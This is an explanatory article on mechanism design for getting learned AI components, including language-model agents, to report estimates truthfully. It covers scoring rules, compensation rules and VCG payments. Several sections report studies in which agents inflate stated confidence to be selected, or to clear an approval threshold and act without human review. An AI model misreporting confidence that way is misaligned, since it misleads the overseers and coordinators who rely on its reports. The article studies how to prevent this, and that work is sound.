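# Paying learned components of an AI system to report their estimates truthfully

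## What are self-interested components, and what would it mean to pay them?

Some AI systems consist of separately trained parts that each hold information the rest of the system lacks, such as how likely an answer is to be right, what an action is worth, or what resources a job will need. A central part collects these estimates and decides whose output to use. If a part is rewarded for being selected, it may gain by misreporting its estimates, and the system then chooses badly. Economists have long worked on the same problem among people in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead participants with private information and their own interests to a good joint decision. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed its best-known payment rules between 1961 and 1973, for auctions, public goods and teams. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues,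 2020) traces the idea's use in machine learning to John Holland's bucket brigade algorithm of 1985, in which parts of a learning system bid against one another for the right to act.

The problem can arise in a system that answers web queries. In *AgentWebBench*, Zhong, Shen and Xiong (2026) gave each of 100 websites its own language-model agent, and only that agent can search the site's documents. A user's agent decides which sites to consult. Publishers are starting to deploy agents like these because they see less and less reason to expose raw pages to other people's AI, and because copyright disputes over training data encourage them to keep control of their content. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then made such agents compete. For each query, six agents propose material and state a probability that it is relevant, and the system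 uses only two.

Suppose the six agents, A to F, privately put their chances of making a relevant contribution at 0.80, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and that an agent earns one unit of credit for being selected, whatever happens afterwards. If all six state these numbers, the system picks A and B and can expect 1.40 relevant contributions. C earns nothing, but if it states 0.65, it displaces B and earns the unit, while the expected number of relevant contributions drops to 1.35. That loss is small, but B can now regain its place by stating 0.70, and D, E and F can overstate their chances too. Once all six state 1.00 and the system breaks the tie at random, it can expect about 0.92 relevant contributions, the same as if it ignored the numbers.

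### What a truthful report requires

Each of the six agents is a *component*, a separately trained part of an AI system with its own objective. The *coordinator* is the part that collects the numbers and chooses the *outcome*, which here is a pair of agents. C's 0.55 is its *private estimate*, which the coordinator cannot see, and the 0.65 it gives the coordinator is its *report*. A *payment* is any quantity the coordinator adds to or subtracts from what a component maximises, and a *mechanism* is the full rule that turns reports into an outcome and payments. The coordinator in the example already uses a poor mechanism, which picks the two agents with the highest reports and sets every payment to zero.

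A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no component gains by misreporting. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a single inequality. For a component $i$ with private estimate $q_i$, facing reports $r_{-i}$ from the others, it comes to

$$v_i\big(f(q_i, r_{-i})\big) - p_i(q_i, r_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big) - p_i(r_i, r_{-i}) \quad \text{for every report } r_i.$$

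Here $f$ gives the outcome, $v_i$ is what that outcome is worth to the component, and $p_i$ is what the component pays (a negative $p_i$ means that it receives something). If the payment depends on how things turn out, both sides are expected values. The function $v_i$ is the same on both sides because a false report can change the outcome and the payment, but not what an outcome is worth to the component. In the example, the inequality fails because C's left-hand side is 0 and its right-hand side, at a report of 0.65, is 1.

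The strength of the guarantee depends on what one assumes about $r_{-i}$. Truthfulness is a *dominant strategy* if the inequality holds whatever the others report, so a component can ignore its rivals. It is only an *equilibrium* if the inequality requires the others to be truthful too, in which case one badly trained or dishonest component can remove everyone else's reason to be truthful. Ng and colleagues prove only an equilibrium for components that act repeatedly. In a single auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, but Chang and colleagues can show only an equilibrium once the value of winning depends on what other components will bid at the next step.

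Misreporting can mean understating a value as well as exaggerating it. In an example from Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, three people report how much they value each possible meeting day, and a scheduler picks the day with the highest total. Alice values Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday at 0, 8 and 10. If everyone reports honestly, Tuesday wins with a total of 19. If Alice lowers her reported value for Tuesday from 8 to 2, her favourite day, Wednesday, wins with 16.

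The same textbook explains why payments are used. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes and participants may rank them in any order, a mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy only by letting one participant decide. Payments offer a way around this theorem because the coordinator can charge Alice for getting Wednesday.

### Where the self-interest comes from

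A component is self-interested if some process pushes its reports in whichever direction raises a particular number, whether or not the component has desires. The process, the number and the form of payment differ a good deal from one system to another.

At one extreme, the designer writes the whole objective. In the system that Chang and colleagues built, each component pairs a fixed operation, such as moving right or rotating an image, with a bidding policy, a small neural network that takes the current state and outputs a bid. The highest bidder performs its operation, and then a new auction begins. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts each bidding policy to increase the value of winning minus the price. The components are self-interested only in the sense that they are trained on this objective. No money is involved, because the payment is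 just a number subtracted from the training reward.

Even with that much control, the designer needs a mechanism and can't simply train the policies to be truthful. Direct training would require the true value of every operation in every state as a target, and the designer doesn't have those values. The policies have to learn them by bidding and observing the results when they win.

Other components already have a reward function, written for a task rather than for an auction. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, simulate a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each cat has its own policy, which gains reward if the robot reaches that cat in time and loses reward if the cat disappears first. The policies bid, and the highest bidder steers the robot for a fixed number of steps. Their interests conflict because the policy for a cat on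 the left gets nothing when the robot turns right. The payment is a deduction from the policy's reward, equal to its bid multiplied by a coefficient between 0 and 1. When Shabadi and Mallik removed the deduction, all the policies overbid and performance fell. When they made it too large, the policies held back from bidding, so the designer has to get the coefficient roughly right.

Shabadi and Mallik describe this deduction as enforcing honest bids, but they prove something weaker than incentive compatibility as defined above. When only winners pay, the policy with the most to gain from control wins it at equilibrium if its lead over the others is large enough. When every bidder pays, that policy wins only with a certain probability. Neither result requires a policy's bid to equal its private estimate. This may be enough for steering a robot, but it is less useful for a coordinator that uses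 the bid values themselves.

Language-model agents are a harder case because they normally have no reward signal while in use. A coordinator can describe a payoff in the prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did. It tells the model what being selected is worth, and perhaps how inaccuracy will be penalized, and asks for a confidence. This payment is only text, so it matters only as far as the model acts on it, which has to be tested for each model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two Llama models in the same auction, and one bid its exact value in all 30 trials while the other did so in only one.

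If another firm owns the agent, the payment can be money, and the self-interest is the firm's. Whether the model itself cares about payoffs hardly matters, because the owner can instruct it, retain control over its training, or overwrite the number it sends. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats companies that supply language models as self-interested in this sense. Each knows its own current cost per unit of work and may misstate it to the customer. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) has suppliers bid before a task and settles the payments after the buyer has evaluated the result. Unlike trained policies, firms can also refuse to take part, so a mechanism for them has to leave an honest supplier no worse off for participating, as well as give it a financial reason to be honest.

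Nearly all the standard mechanisms make one assumption about every one of these components, and the inequality above already contains it. By subtracting the payment from the value of the outcome, the inequality treats a unit of payment as counting the same whichever outcome occurs and however much the component has already received. Economists call this *quasi-linear utility*. In the meeting example it means that there is a definite sum, $8, at which Alice doesn't mind whether the group meets on Monday for free or on Tuesday at that price. (A stronger assumption, transferable utility, adds that a unit is worth the same to every component.)

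The assumption holds for a bidding policy because the designer wrote the subtraction into the objective. It also holds for the cat-feeding policies, whose training maximises reward minus deductions. It is a fair approximation for a firm when the sums are small. For a language model that has read about a payoff in its prompt, there is no identifiable subtraction. Zhou and colleagues assume quasi-linear utility in their proofs, along with indifference to risk and no concern for later rounds.

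### Wrong estimates, false reports and misused reports

A coordinator can choose the wrong two components even when none of them would gain by misreporting. In the earlier example, C reported 0.65 and displaced B. That may have been C's true private estimate, even though material of that kind is relevant only 55% of the time. The coordinator would make the same mistake, but the fault would lie in C's estimate. C would be miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match observed frequencies. The remedy would be better training or a correction based on past results. Rewarding truthful reports would not help, because C already reports its actual estimate.

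Zhou and colleagues separate the two faults by recording each agent's confidence before it learns of any payoff and treating that fixed record as its private estimate. They then ask for the confidence again under several payoff conditions, including a neutral one, because a model asked twice may answer differently by chance. The difference that remains after comparison with the neutral condition is strategic misreporting. When rewarded only for being selected, the language models raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Payments for reporting address this fault, the gap between a component's estimate and its report.

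Good calibration does not remove the incentive to misreport. If an agent misreports, the coordinator gets little benefit from the accuracy of its private estimate. Zhou and colleagues tested six agents, and the two that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the most accurate private estimates, with a mean squared error of 0.138 against more than 0.5 for the smaller Qwen models. A program then computed the most profitable report for each agent under a flawed payment rule, which rewarded accuracy but left the reward for selection in place. It moved the DeepSeek agents' reports furthest from their estimates, by 0.668 on average against about 0.2 for the others. Zhou and colleagues rightly caution that this does not show DeepSeek is more inclined to deceive, since the program chose the reports and much depends on how far an estimate lies from the cutoff.

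A coordinator can also misuse sound estimates that are reported truthfully. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of a simulated rabbit with two modules. FindFood receives a reward of 1 for a meal and loses 0.1 for each hungry step. AvoidWolf loses 1 for meeting the wolf and receives 0.1 for each safe step. The coordinator adds the modules' value estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, the rabbit performed worse. AvoidWolf's reports were still truthful, but the coordinator was adding estimates measured in different units.

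The mismatch can be subtler than a difference in units. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also add up value estimates from modules with separate reward functions. They found that the total leads to the best overall behaviour if each module learns with an algorithm called Sarsa, and to worse behaviour if each uses the better-known Q-learning. A Q-learning module estimates an action's value as if it will choose every later action itself. That estimate would be reasonable if the module had sole control, but the coordinator needs the action's value when the modules share control.

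More accurate estimates can still lead to worse choices. When Zhou and colleagues had their agents discuss and revise their confidences together, the mean squared error fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the documents the system selected using those estimates also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364 on a standard ranking measure. In the extreme case where all six agents of the opening example reported 0.46, their average chance, they would be perfectly calibrated as a group, but the coordinator would have no basis for choosing two of them.

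Adding payments also does not guarantee that the coordinator interprets honest reports correctly. Ng and colleagues describe two agents at the mouth of a tunnel that has room for one, with a treasure at the far end that the first agent values at 100 and the second at 90. If both report those values, a second-price auction sends in the first agent, which pays 90 and comes out 10 ahead. But suppose the first agent subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports that entering is worth 10, while the second still reports 90. The auction then sends in the second agent, even though it values the treasure less. Both agents honestly reported what they thought entering was worth, but the first gave its value after the payment and the second gave its value before it.

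## Can a score for accuracy make a component report its true estimate?

When the coordinator can find out later whether an answer was right, it can pay each component according to how well its report matched the result. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score of this kind in 1950, for checking weather forecasts. In the form that Zhou and colleagues use, a component that reports $r$ receives $1-(r-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if its answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. A component whose private estimate is $q$ then expects

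$$q\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-q)\,[1-r^2] \;=\; 1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2.$$

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero at $r=q$ and lowers the score everywhere else, so only the honest report maximizes the score. Honesty is also a dominant strategy because the other components' reports don't enter the calculation.

The square matters because if the coordinator paid $1-|r-y|$ instead, the expected payment would be $1-q+r(2q-1)$, which rises with $r$ whenever $q$ is above one half. A component with an estimate of 0.55 would then do best by reporting 1. A payment based on a forecast and the actual outcome is a *proper scoring rule* if no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, and it is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability the component gave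 to the actual outcome.

There is a simple recipe for all such scores. Let $G(q)$ be the score that an honest component with estimate $q$ expects. For a yes-or-no result, a score is proper exactly when it has the form

$$S(r,y) = G(r) + G'(r)\,(y-r)$$

for some convex function $G$, and strictly proper when $G$ is strictly convex. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, credit the result to work by McCarthy and Savage. By reporting $r$, the component picks the line that touches the curve $G$ at $r$, and its expected score is the height of that line at its true estimate $q$. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so the component does best by picking the line that touches at $q$. For the Brier score the curve is $1-q+q^2$. A more sharply curved $G$ makes a given misreport more expensive, which becomes important below.

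Proper scores can also be built from ordinary decisions. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that any decision problem yields one if the action chosen is the best one assuming the report is true, and the forecaster receives the payoff from that action. The forecaster can't gain by misleading someone who is deciding on its behalf. But a component can gain by misreporting when the coordinator decides on its own behalf and the component has a stake in the decision.

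### The prize for crossing a cutoff

Component C in the six-agent example has a private estimate of 0.55. Suppose its reward is a Brier score plus 0.10 if it is selected, and that reporting 0.60 gets it selected. Reporting 0.60 instead of its true estimate lowers its expected accuracy score by $0.05^2$, or 0.0025, but gains it 0.10, which is forty times as much.

The coordinator can multiply the score by a weight $\eta$. A deviation of size $d$ that crosses the cutoff and wins a prize $b$ then pays whenever

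$$b > \eta\, d^2,$$

as Zhou and colleagues prove. For C the weight must reach 40 before the loss matches the prize. For a component with an estimate of 0.59 it must reach 1,000, and no finite weight works for every component, because an estimate can lie arbitrarily close to the cutoff. The prize is a jump, while the score lost is quadratic and almost vanishes for small deviations.

Raising the weight narrows the range of estimates at which the component gains by lying. This range extends from $\sqrt{b/\eta}$ below the cutoff up to the cutoff itself. With a prize of 0.10, it runs from about 0.28 to 0.60 at a weight of 1, and from 0.55 to 0.60 at a weight of 40. But halving the range takes four times the weight, and the payments grow in proportion. At a weight of 40, the coordinator may pay out as much as 40 units to counter a prize of 0.10. If the component is trained on the sum of the prize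 and the accuracy payment, that sum will mostly train it to forecast.

Near-ties still cause harm. C is only 0.05 worse than the component it displaces, but its rivals then exaggerate too, as in the opening example, and the cutoff rises.

When Zhou and colleagues told their language-model agents that only selection counted, 95.8% of those that could cross the cutoff did so. When they added a Brier score to the stated payoff, the average rise in confidence fell from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

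### Subtracting the component's stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, removes the expert's gain from influencing the decision instead of trying to outweigh it. In his example, a mayor must hold a ceremony either in the town park or in a private banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the probability of rain and rents the hall if that probability is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it.

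To put numbers on it, let the threshold be 0.40, the forecaster's true estimate 0.30 and the kickback 0.10. Under a Brier score alone, raising the forecast to 0.40 costs 0.01 and gains 0.10. The mayor's remedy is to deduct 0.10 from the forecaster's score whenever she rents the hall. In general, if $\pi(r)$ is the decision that follows report $r$, and $b(d,y)$ is what decision $d$ is worth to the component when the result is $y$, the coordinator pays

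$$C(r,y) = S(r,y) - b\big(\pi(r),y\big).$$

Boutilier calls this a *compensation rule*. The payment subtracts the $b$ that the component gains from the decision, leaving only the score $S$. If $S$ is strictly proper, honesty is again the unique best report. He also proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. So a coordinator that always takes the best-looking decision needs the value of the component's stake to make honesty optimal, whatever score it uses.

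It doesn't have to reveal its own plans, though. The mayor can announce the score and promise to deduct the forecaster's stake in whatever she decides, without disclosing her threshold. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction works less well, because a forecaster who can guess roughly where the threshold lies still has reason to exaggerate estimates close to it.

The deduction can leave an honest component worse off than not taking part. If the forecaster expects the mayor to choose the hall anyway, he may prefer to say nothing and keep the kickback. To prevent this whatever the forecaster expects, the mayor must pay him enough that honest reporting is worth at least as much to him as his favourite decision. This costs nothing if the two always want the same thing, but if their interests clash, it can cost as much as the largest difference in what any two decisions are worth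 to the forecaster. Boutilier advises consulting experts whose interests are small or align with the decision maker's, or who have no choice about taking part. The last condition holds for trained policies but not for outside firms.

If the coordinator in an AI system gives components credit for being selected, it knows the stake exactly, but deducting that credit has the same effect as never awarding it. The rule is useful when the stake comes from somewhere else, such as a component's own task reward or a supplier's business. For instance, a website's agent may bring its owner readers each time a user's agent consults it, and the coordinator can only estimate what those readers are worth.

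Boutilier bounds the gain from misreporting when the coordinator knows each stake only to within an interval of width $\delta$ and deducts a guess from inside that interval. A component can gain at most $2\delta$, because the coordinator may guess too low for the decision that the lie leads to and too high for the decision that an honest report would have led to. If the coordinator always guesses at the same point of the interval, such as the midpoint, the two errors add up to at most $\delta$, so the component can gain no more than that.

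The limit on the gain from misreporting also limits the size of the misreport, since a component won't give up more score than it can gain. With a Brier score of weight $\eta$ and midpoint guesses, the misreport can be no larger than $\sqrt{\delta/\eta}$. If the coordinator's estimate of the stakes is accurate to within 0.01 and the weight is 1, this bound is 0.10. Halving the bound requires estimating the stakes four times as precisely. Boutilier has a better bound, proportional to $\delta$, but it requires a curve $G$ with a sharp bend at the component's belief, and the Brier curve is smooth. No convex curve can bend sharply everywhere, but one can do so at the few beliefs where the decision changes. Boutilier suggests concentrating the curvature there, since a misreport that leaves the decision unchanged doesn't harm the coordinator.

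The coordinator's own loss is also limited, because the two decisions are equally good for it at the point where it switches between them. With a misreport of at most $d$, it loses no more than $d$ times the rate at which the two decisions' values diverge. If each extra percentage point in the chance of rain makes the park \$100 worse relative to the hall, a misreport of up to ten points costs the mayor at most \$1,000.

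### When only the chosen option produces a result

The mayor learns whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, but a coordinator that picks one of two plans usually learns only how the chosen plan turned out. As a result, the Brier score no longer ensures that a component does best by reporting its true estimate, even if the component has no stake in the decision.

Suppose a component privately gives plan A a 0.5 chance of success and plan B a 0.1 chance, and the coordinator runs whichever plan has the higher report. If the component reports honestly, the coordinator runs A and the expected Brier score is 0.75. If it reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the coordinator runs B and the expected score is 0.91. The false report raises the expected score because B has a 0.9 chance of failing, which makes its outcome easier to forecast than A's. The coordinator doesn't run A, so the false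 report about it is never tested.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that no score which treats success and failure symmetrically avoids this problem when the coordinator always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success. They also found an asymmetric score that does. It gives $2r-r^2$ if the chosen plan succeeds and $-r^2$ if it fails, which is the Brier penalty plus one unit for success. An honest component's expected score is now $q^2$, or 0.25 from plan A against 0.01 from plan B, so it scores higher on average when the coordinator runs the better plan. Misstating the chosen plan's chances lowers the component's expected score, but the guarantee is a little weaker than strict properness because false numbers for the rejected plan don't affect the score if they leave the choice unchanged.

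*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) proposes terms that help explain why this score works. The payment, $2r\,y-r^2$, is the same as if the component bought $2r$ shares in the plan, each paying 1 on success, for a total price of $r^2$. The price of each share rises steadily and reaches $r$ at the last one bought, so the component keeps buying until the price equals its true estimate. Once it holds shares, it has an incentive to make the plan succeed.

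Edge cases aside, every proper score for a recommendation provably amounts to giving or selling the component shares in the coordinator's project. This limits what the coordinator can learn. It can give strict incentives for an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of the recommended action's expected value, but not for reporting anything else about that action's results. If the only possible results are success and failure, the expected value is all there is to know. With more possible results, the coordinator can't strictly reward a component for being right about the variance, or about the chance of a particular disaster, without also rewarding it for recommending predictable actions. This is a serious restriction when rare failures matter.

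Randomising the choice removes the restriction. Chen and Kash show that a strictly proper score exists whenever the coordinator gives every option some chance of being chosen. One such score is the ordinary accuracy score for the option tried, divided by the probability of trying it. The expected payment is then the sum of the accuracy scores for all the options, and the report's influence on the choice cancels out. But the coordinator must sometimes take an option it believes to be worse. If it does so 1% of the time, it multiplies the score by 100 on those occasions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that this causes high variance and large worst-case losses, and suggests asking for forecasts of a related quantity that the coordinator can observe whichever option it takes.

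Using several components creates another problem. In a decision market, participants take turns revising a shared set of estimates, and each is rewarded for how much their revision improves the score. Othman and Sandholm consider a participant who believes that two options have success chances of 0.80 and 0.75, while the market shows 0.80 and 0.30. Correcting the 0.30 to 0.75 earns nothing, because the coordinator will still choose the first option and never test the second. Raising it to 0.81 makes the coordinator choose the second option, and the participant can expect a profit. Later participants with the same beliefs have no reason to correct the estimate.

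Competition between components can also help. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a component can raise its score only by lowering the others', so none gains by steering the coordinator towards an easily predicted option. With two or more components, the coordinator can judge each option by the most favourable forecast it receives and choose the one that looks best. In any equilibrium, that is the option it would prefer. Unlike the Brier guarantee for a single component, this result holds only in equilibrium.

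*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats all these remedies as interchangeable ways of getting a result that can be observed whatever the component advises. A coordinator of AI components can sometimes get one more directly, by checking a random sample of the answers or retrieved documents it didn't use, as in the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues build on Boutilier's rule. It can't do this for a plan that nobody carried out, because there is no result to check.

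### Confidence reports that earn autonomy

In many AI systems the prize is permission to act. A coding agent states that it is 92% confident in a change, and the system lets it commit the change without human review if the number is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, model this with a component that picks an action, reports a confidence $r$ and receives

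$$w_C\,S(r,q) + w_A\,g(r)\,R.$$

Here $S$ is the expected value of a strictly proper score, $g(r)$ is the probability that the system approves the action, and $R$ is the task reward if it does. The weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set the importance of accuracy and of acting alone. The paper concludes that no policy can be fully helpful, fully calibrated and fully autonomous at once.

The theorem shows only that, under its assumptions, a component cannot be fully helpful, fully calibrated and fully autonomous at once. A fully helpful component always picks the action with the highest task reward, a fully calibrated one reports the true success probability on every decision, and a fully autonomous one gets every action approved. The main assumption is that on some share of tasks, even the best action's success probability is below the approval threshold, which is the lowest report at which the system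 is at least as likely to approve as to refuse. On those tasks, a fully helpful and calibrated component picks the best action and reports its true success probability, so the system approves the action less than half the time and the component is not fully autonomous.

The argument is that an honest component won't get everything approved by a system designed to refuse some honest reports, which is what most designers would want. It doesn't involve an incentive to lie. Paying for honesty doesn't conflict with the theorem, and no payment could make the theorem false.

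The theorem also depends on an unusually strict definition of calibration. Lovén and colleagues point out that it fails under the ordinary definition, which requires only that reported probabilities match observed frequencies. A component could then report its average success rate on every task, like the six agents that all reported 0.46, and get everything approved if that average meets the threshold.

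Their results on incentives matter more for the question of payment. With a sharp threshold $t$, a component whose estimate $q$ falls below it gains by exaggerating whenever $w_A R > w_C(t-q)^2$, which is the earlier cutoff inequality with approval as the prize. Making approval gradual does not restore honesty, because a small exaggeration barely lowers the expected accuracy score but already raises the chance of approval. For a small prize and a Brier score, the best report lies above the true estimate by about $w_A R\,g'(q)/(2w_C)$. In general, a smooth strictly proper score plus a smooth bonus based on the report is strictly proper only if the bonus is constant. This counts against Boutilier's suggestion, made without a full analysis, that randomising the decision could restore truthfulness when the score is convex enough. With a smooth score, randomising reduces the exaggeration but does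 not eliminate it.

Detecting an exaggerated estimate afterwards takes many observations, and the number needed grows as $1/\Delta^2$ for an exaggeration of size $\Delta$. The bound that Lovén and colleagues use in their proof implies that about 2,400 observations are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.05 with error rates of 5%.

The designer in this model cannot subtract the component's stake as Boutilier would, because it controls only the score and the approval rule, and the reward for acting belongs to the component. A designer that also controls the training reward, or can charge the component's owner, could deduct $w_A R$ whenever it approves an action. That would remove the incentive to exaggerate, provided that the designer knows $R$.

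A designer without that option can still get the right approvals from false reports by raising the threshold. Suppose the designer wants to approve every action with at least a 0.60 chance of success, the prize for approval is 0.10 and the Brier score has a weight of 1. The designer sets the threshold at $0.60+\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 0.92. A component with an estimate of exactly 0.60 would expect to lose 0.10 in score by reporting 0.92, which equals the prize. Components with estimates between 0.60 and 0.92 exaggerate and get approval, while one at 0.55 would lose about 0.13 to gain 0.10, so it reports honestly and the system refuses it. Lovén and colleagues prove that this method gives ideal approvals when the prize is the same for every task and the component doesn't switch to a different action. The method fails if the prize is too large. With a prize of 0.20, even a threshold of 1 would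 not deter some components with estimates below 0.60 from exaggerating. And since all components between 0.60 and 0.92 report the same number, the coordinator can't use these reports to rank the actions it has approved.

Lovén and colleagues' experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. For each task they sampled up to 32 answers, took the model's average token probability as its confidence, and kept the answer with the highest combined payoff. With no bonus for clearing the threshold, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier error compared with taking a single one. With a bonus four times the weight of the accuracy score, the error was 41% higher than with no bonus. On tasks the model usually got wrong, confidences clustered just above the threshold. The pattern held for two other models. But a program that had the payoff formula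 and the correct answers chose which answers to keep, and the models never responded to an incentive. The experiment therefore confirms which reports earn the highest payoff, but doesn't show that a trained component would learn to exaggerate. Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt that it would if the threshold is sharp, because honesty is then a local peak of the payoff and a component that adjusts its reports only in small steps can stay honest.

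The more practical of their two proposed solutions is to have a separate critic estimate the chance of success, instead of the component that benefits from the report. The designer trains the critic only on accuracy, with no reward for approval, so the Brier score again rewards truthful estimates. (The other solution sends doubtful tasks to a trusted delegate, but it assumes that the designer can enforce honest reporting.) The critic needs access to the information available to the acting component, and small errors matter more for safety than for its score. If its estimates are off by a typical amount $\sigma$, its expected Brier score falls in proportion to $\sigma^2$, but the share of tasks that it wrongly lets through grows in proportion to $\sigma$.

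## How can the coordinator charge a component for its effect on the others?

An accuracy score has nothing to check when the coordinator rejects an option. The coordinator can still make honesty the best report by charging each component for what its presence costs the others. Suppose three trained policies share a robot that can drive to room A or room B. Each reports what each room is worth to it, and the coordinator picks the room with the higher total. Take these true values:

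| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Component 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

If all three are honest, the robot drives to A. Without component 1 it would have driven to B, and the other two would have had 5 between them instead of 0. Component 1 therefore pays 5 and comes out 1 ahead. Components 2 and 3 pay nothing, because the robot would drive to A with or without either of them. This payment is the *pivot charge*, and a coordinator that picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and levies pivot charges is using the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*, or VCG. (With a single item for sale, VCG is the second-price auction.)

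Suppose A is really worth only 4 to component 1. If it reports 4, the robot drives to B, because 5 is more than 4, and component 1 gets nothing and pays nothing. If it reports 6, the robot drives to A, and component 1 loses 1, because it pays 5 for a destination worth 4 to it.

Component 2 can't gain by exaggerating either. With the original values, it could send the robot to B by reporting 5 instead of 3, which would raise B's total to 7. But without component 2, the robot would drive to A. The other two components value A at 6 and B at 2, so component 2 would pay the difference of 4 for a room worth 3 to it.

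In both cases, the report affects whether the coordinator chooses the component's preferred option, but not the price the component pays for it. Component 1 pays 5 for A whether it reports 6 or 60.

### Why no report beats the truth

The general rule comes from Groves (1973), *Incentives in Teams*, which considers a firm whose head office makes a decision affecting several subunits. Each subunit's manager knows the local conditions and may raise the subunit's own profit by sending the head office false information. Sharing the firm's total profit would align the managers' interests, but they would all lose when one of them performed badly. Groves instead pays each manager the subunit's own profit plus the profit that the head office expects the other subunits to make, given all the messages, minus a fixed charge. The head office can calculate these payments without knowing whether any message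 is accurate.

For the coordinator of an AI system, let $v_i(x)$ be the true value of outcome $x$ to component $i$, and $r_i(x)$ the value it reports. Let $R_{-i}(x)$ be the total value that all the other components report for $x$. The coordinator chooses the outcome $x^*$ that maximises $r_i(x)+R_{-i}(x)$. A *Groves payment* then charges component $i$

$$p_i = h_i - R_{-i}(x^*),$$

where $h_i$ is any number that the coordinator computes without using component $i$'s report. The component is left with

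$$v_i(x^*) - p_i = v_i(x^*) + R_{-i}(x^*) - h_i.$$

The component can't change $h_i$, so it does best when the coordinator picks the outcome that maximises $v_i(x)+R_{-i}(x)$. The coordinator picks the outcome that maximises $r_i(x)+R_{-i}(x)$. If the component reports $r_i=v_i$, the two sums are the same, and no other report can get it a better outcome. This holds whether or not the other reports are true, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

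The proof assumes that the component's utility is quasi-linear, so that it maximises $v_i(x^*)-p_i$. It also assumes that the component's value is *private*, meaning that $v_i(x)$ doesn't depend on information that only another component has.

The simplest choice is $h_i=0$. Each component then receives the reported value of the outcome to all the others, so its payoff equals the total for the group. In the example, the coordinator would pay nothing to component 1 and 6 each to components 2 and 3, which makes 12 for a decision worth 6. The pivot charge sets $h_i$ to the highest total that the others could have had without component $i$:

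$$p_i = \max_x R_{-i}(x) - R_{-i}(x^*).$$

In the robot example the charge is never negative, because the others could have had either room without component $i$. If the chosen outcome needs the component's own work, the others may be worse off without that component. The charge is then negative, so the coordinator pays the component. An honest component's payoff is the best total with it minus the best total without it. As Ng and colleagues note, this payoff can't be negative if no outcome has a negative value for any component, because adding a component then never lowers the best total. If outcomes can have negative values, a component that the chosen outcome harms can have a negative payoff.

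*On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) cites a proof that if a coordinator must always achieve the highest total, only Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy. Among the mechanisms that also leave honest participants no worse off for taking part, VCG costs the coordinator least.

The coordinator may also care about something other than the total. *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents*, a research note, describes a hypothetical case in which several chatbots jointly write a reply and one or more of them may gain from misleading the user. VCG would give such a chatbot a reason to report honestly how much it values a misleading reply, but the coordinator would then add that value to the total like any other. The coordinator can avoid this by giving each outcome a fixed bonus or penalty, and it can give some components more weight than others. Curry, Thoma and colleagues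 (2024) show in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* that honesty stays optimal if the coordinator adjusts the payments to match. They also cite Kevin Roberts's theorem that, with three or more outcomes and no restriction on what components may value, only rules of this form can be truthful. Under those conditions, for instance, no truthful rule could always choose the outcome that is best for the worst-off component.

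### Difference rewards

Engineers who train groups of learning agents use a similar subtraction for another reason. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, start from a single measure $G$ of how well the whole group does. Rewarding every agent with $G$ gives them all the right goal, but in a large group an agent can hardly tell how its own action changed $G$, because so many others affect it too. Wolpert and Tumer therefore reward agent $i$ with

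$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is its action, $a_{-i}$ are the others' actions and $c_i$ is a fixed default, such as doing nothing. Because the agent's action doesn't enter the subtracted term, any change that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. But much of the noise from the other agents cancels.

They tested this *difference reward* on a problem in which each agent picks nights of the week to visit a bar, and a night is a failure if too few or too many agents turn up. Agents rewarded with $G$ did adequately in small groups but worse as the group grew. Difference rewards mostly worked much better in large groups. The best default was an imaginary average action that spread the agent's attendance over the whole week, which worked better than removing the agent altogether.

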